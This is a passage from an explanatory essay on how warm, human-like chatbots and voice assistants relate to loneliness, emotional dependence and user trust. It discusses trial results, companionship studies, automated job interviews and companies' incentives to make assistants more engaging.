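The trial also doesn't prove that the voice makes no difference. Each type of chatbot had about 330 users, enough to detect a large average effect but perhaps not a small one. Average dependence was only 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, so there was plenty of room for it to rise. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using any of these versions for four weeks was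 better or worse than using none.

An average can also hide harm to a few people. Phang and colleagues separately analysed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. Most rarely or never showed signs of emotional involvement, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, the engaging voice with free choice of topic was the most common condition among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most. That tenth was only about 98 people across nine conditions, so a few participants could have determined which condition was most common.

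People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with it, so loneliness may just as easily have caused the heavier use as resulted from it.

The conversations also show that text can be warmer than speech. An automated check classed 47 per cent of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43 per cent of its messages in the engaging voice and 29 per cent in the neutral voice. People who typed disclosed more about themselves than those who spoke, perhaps because others couldn't overhear them. The engaging voice drew more small talk than the neutral one, but not consistently more emotion.

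### Isolated users, task users and companies

The evidence on whether chatbots help lonely people is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with a person did, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's report of De Freitas's seminar. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had first-year students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short daily journal entry. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same benefits as texting the fellow student. 404 Media reports that only the human contact had a significant effect, and that a separate twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness.

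First-year students are surrounded by possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the texting study, suggests in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that chatbot companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. This fits with one older woman's pleasure at having Alexa say goodnight. An isolated user could enjoy that and still benefit from an assistant that does not offer to replace people. If asked to check in every day, such an assistant could suggest setting a reminder and ask who else might ring.

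People using an assistant for a task have less need for companionship from it. Luger and Sellen's participants mostly used their assistants when their hands or attention were busy, for instance while cycling, driving or looking after children. They gave the assistant their full attention only when playing with it or finding out what it could do. But some human-like behaviour saves effort. One man praised Siri for reading out a message and then asking whether he wanted to reply, which he said was "almost like you're having a conversation with your co-driver". The question was useful because it followed from the message, and it didn't need to be warm.

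Companies may or may not share these interests. A recruitment firm wants complete interviews, so it has reason to make its AI natural enough that applicants don't hang up, but little reason to make it charming. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, so the firm may also save less labour than it hopes. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a stronger reason to add warmth. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent about 11 per cent more time a day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. Those extra minutes would look like success in a company's usage figures, whether they came from enjoyment, loneliness or slower answers.

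### Objections to machines and objections to the assistants of 2019

Some of the objections recorded in 2019 were about the assistants of that year, and others were about machines in general. One way to tell them apart is to ask what change would have satisfied the person who made each one.

People who call an assistant literal or flat, or complain that it stops after one answer, are asking for better software, much of which now exists. Reactions to automated interviews may also have improved as the software did. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that studies from 2019 and 2020 found differences in perceived fairness and social presence, and examined two-way communication as a possible explanation. Jabarian and Henkel's AI could hold a two-way conversation, and applicants rated it about as fair as a human recruiter. The studies differ too much to establish a trend,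 but they give no reason to think dislike of automated interviewers is permanent.

Better software cannot answer the objection that an assistant has never eaten the meal it recommends. Nor can it answer the objection that the assistant is insincere, which if anything becomes stronger when an invented memory sounds convincing. Designers can avoid both objections without any technical advance by not having the assistant claim such experiences.

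Other objections concerned the relationship between people and assistants. The participant in Clark and colleagues' interviews who thought a friend must be free to refuse added that people would "throw those things out the window" if assistants did so. Current assistants do refuse some requests, but their owners can still switch them off or replace them, and would keep that power even if the assistants talked perfectly.

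The listener who pictured a "Silicon Valley guy" writing Alexa's line about *The X-Files* was objecting to a company's influence on the conversation. A language model may produce a sentence that nobody wrote, but a company still trains the model and decides how warm it should be. Because users can no longer spot a scripted line, the conversation is smoother and the company's influence is harder to notice.
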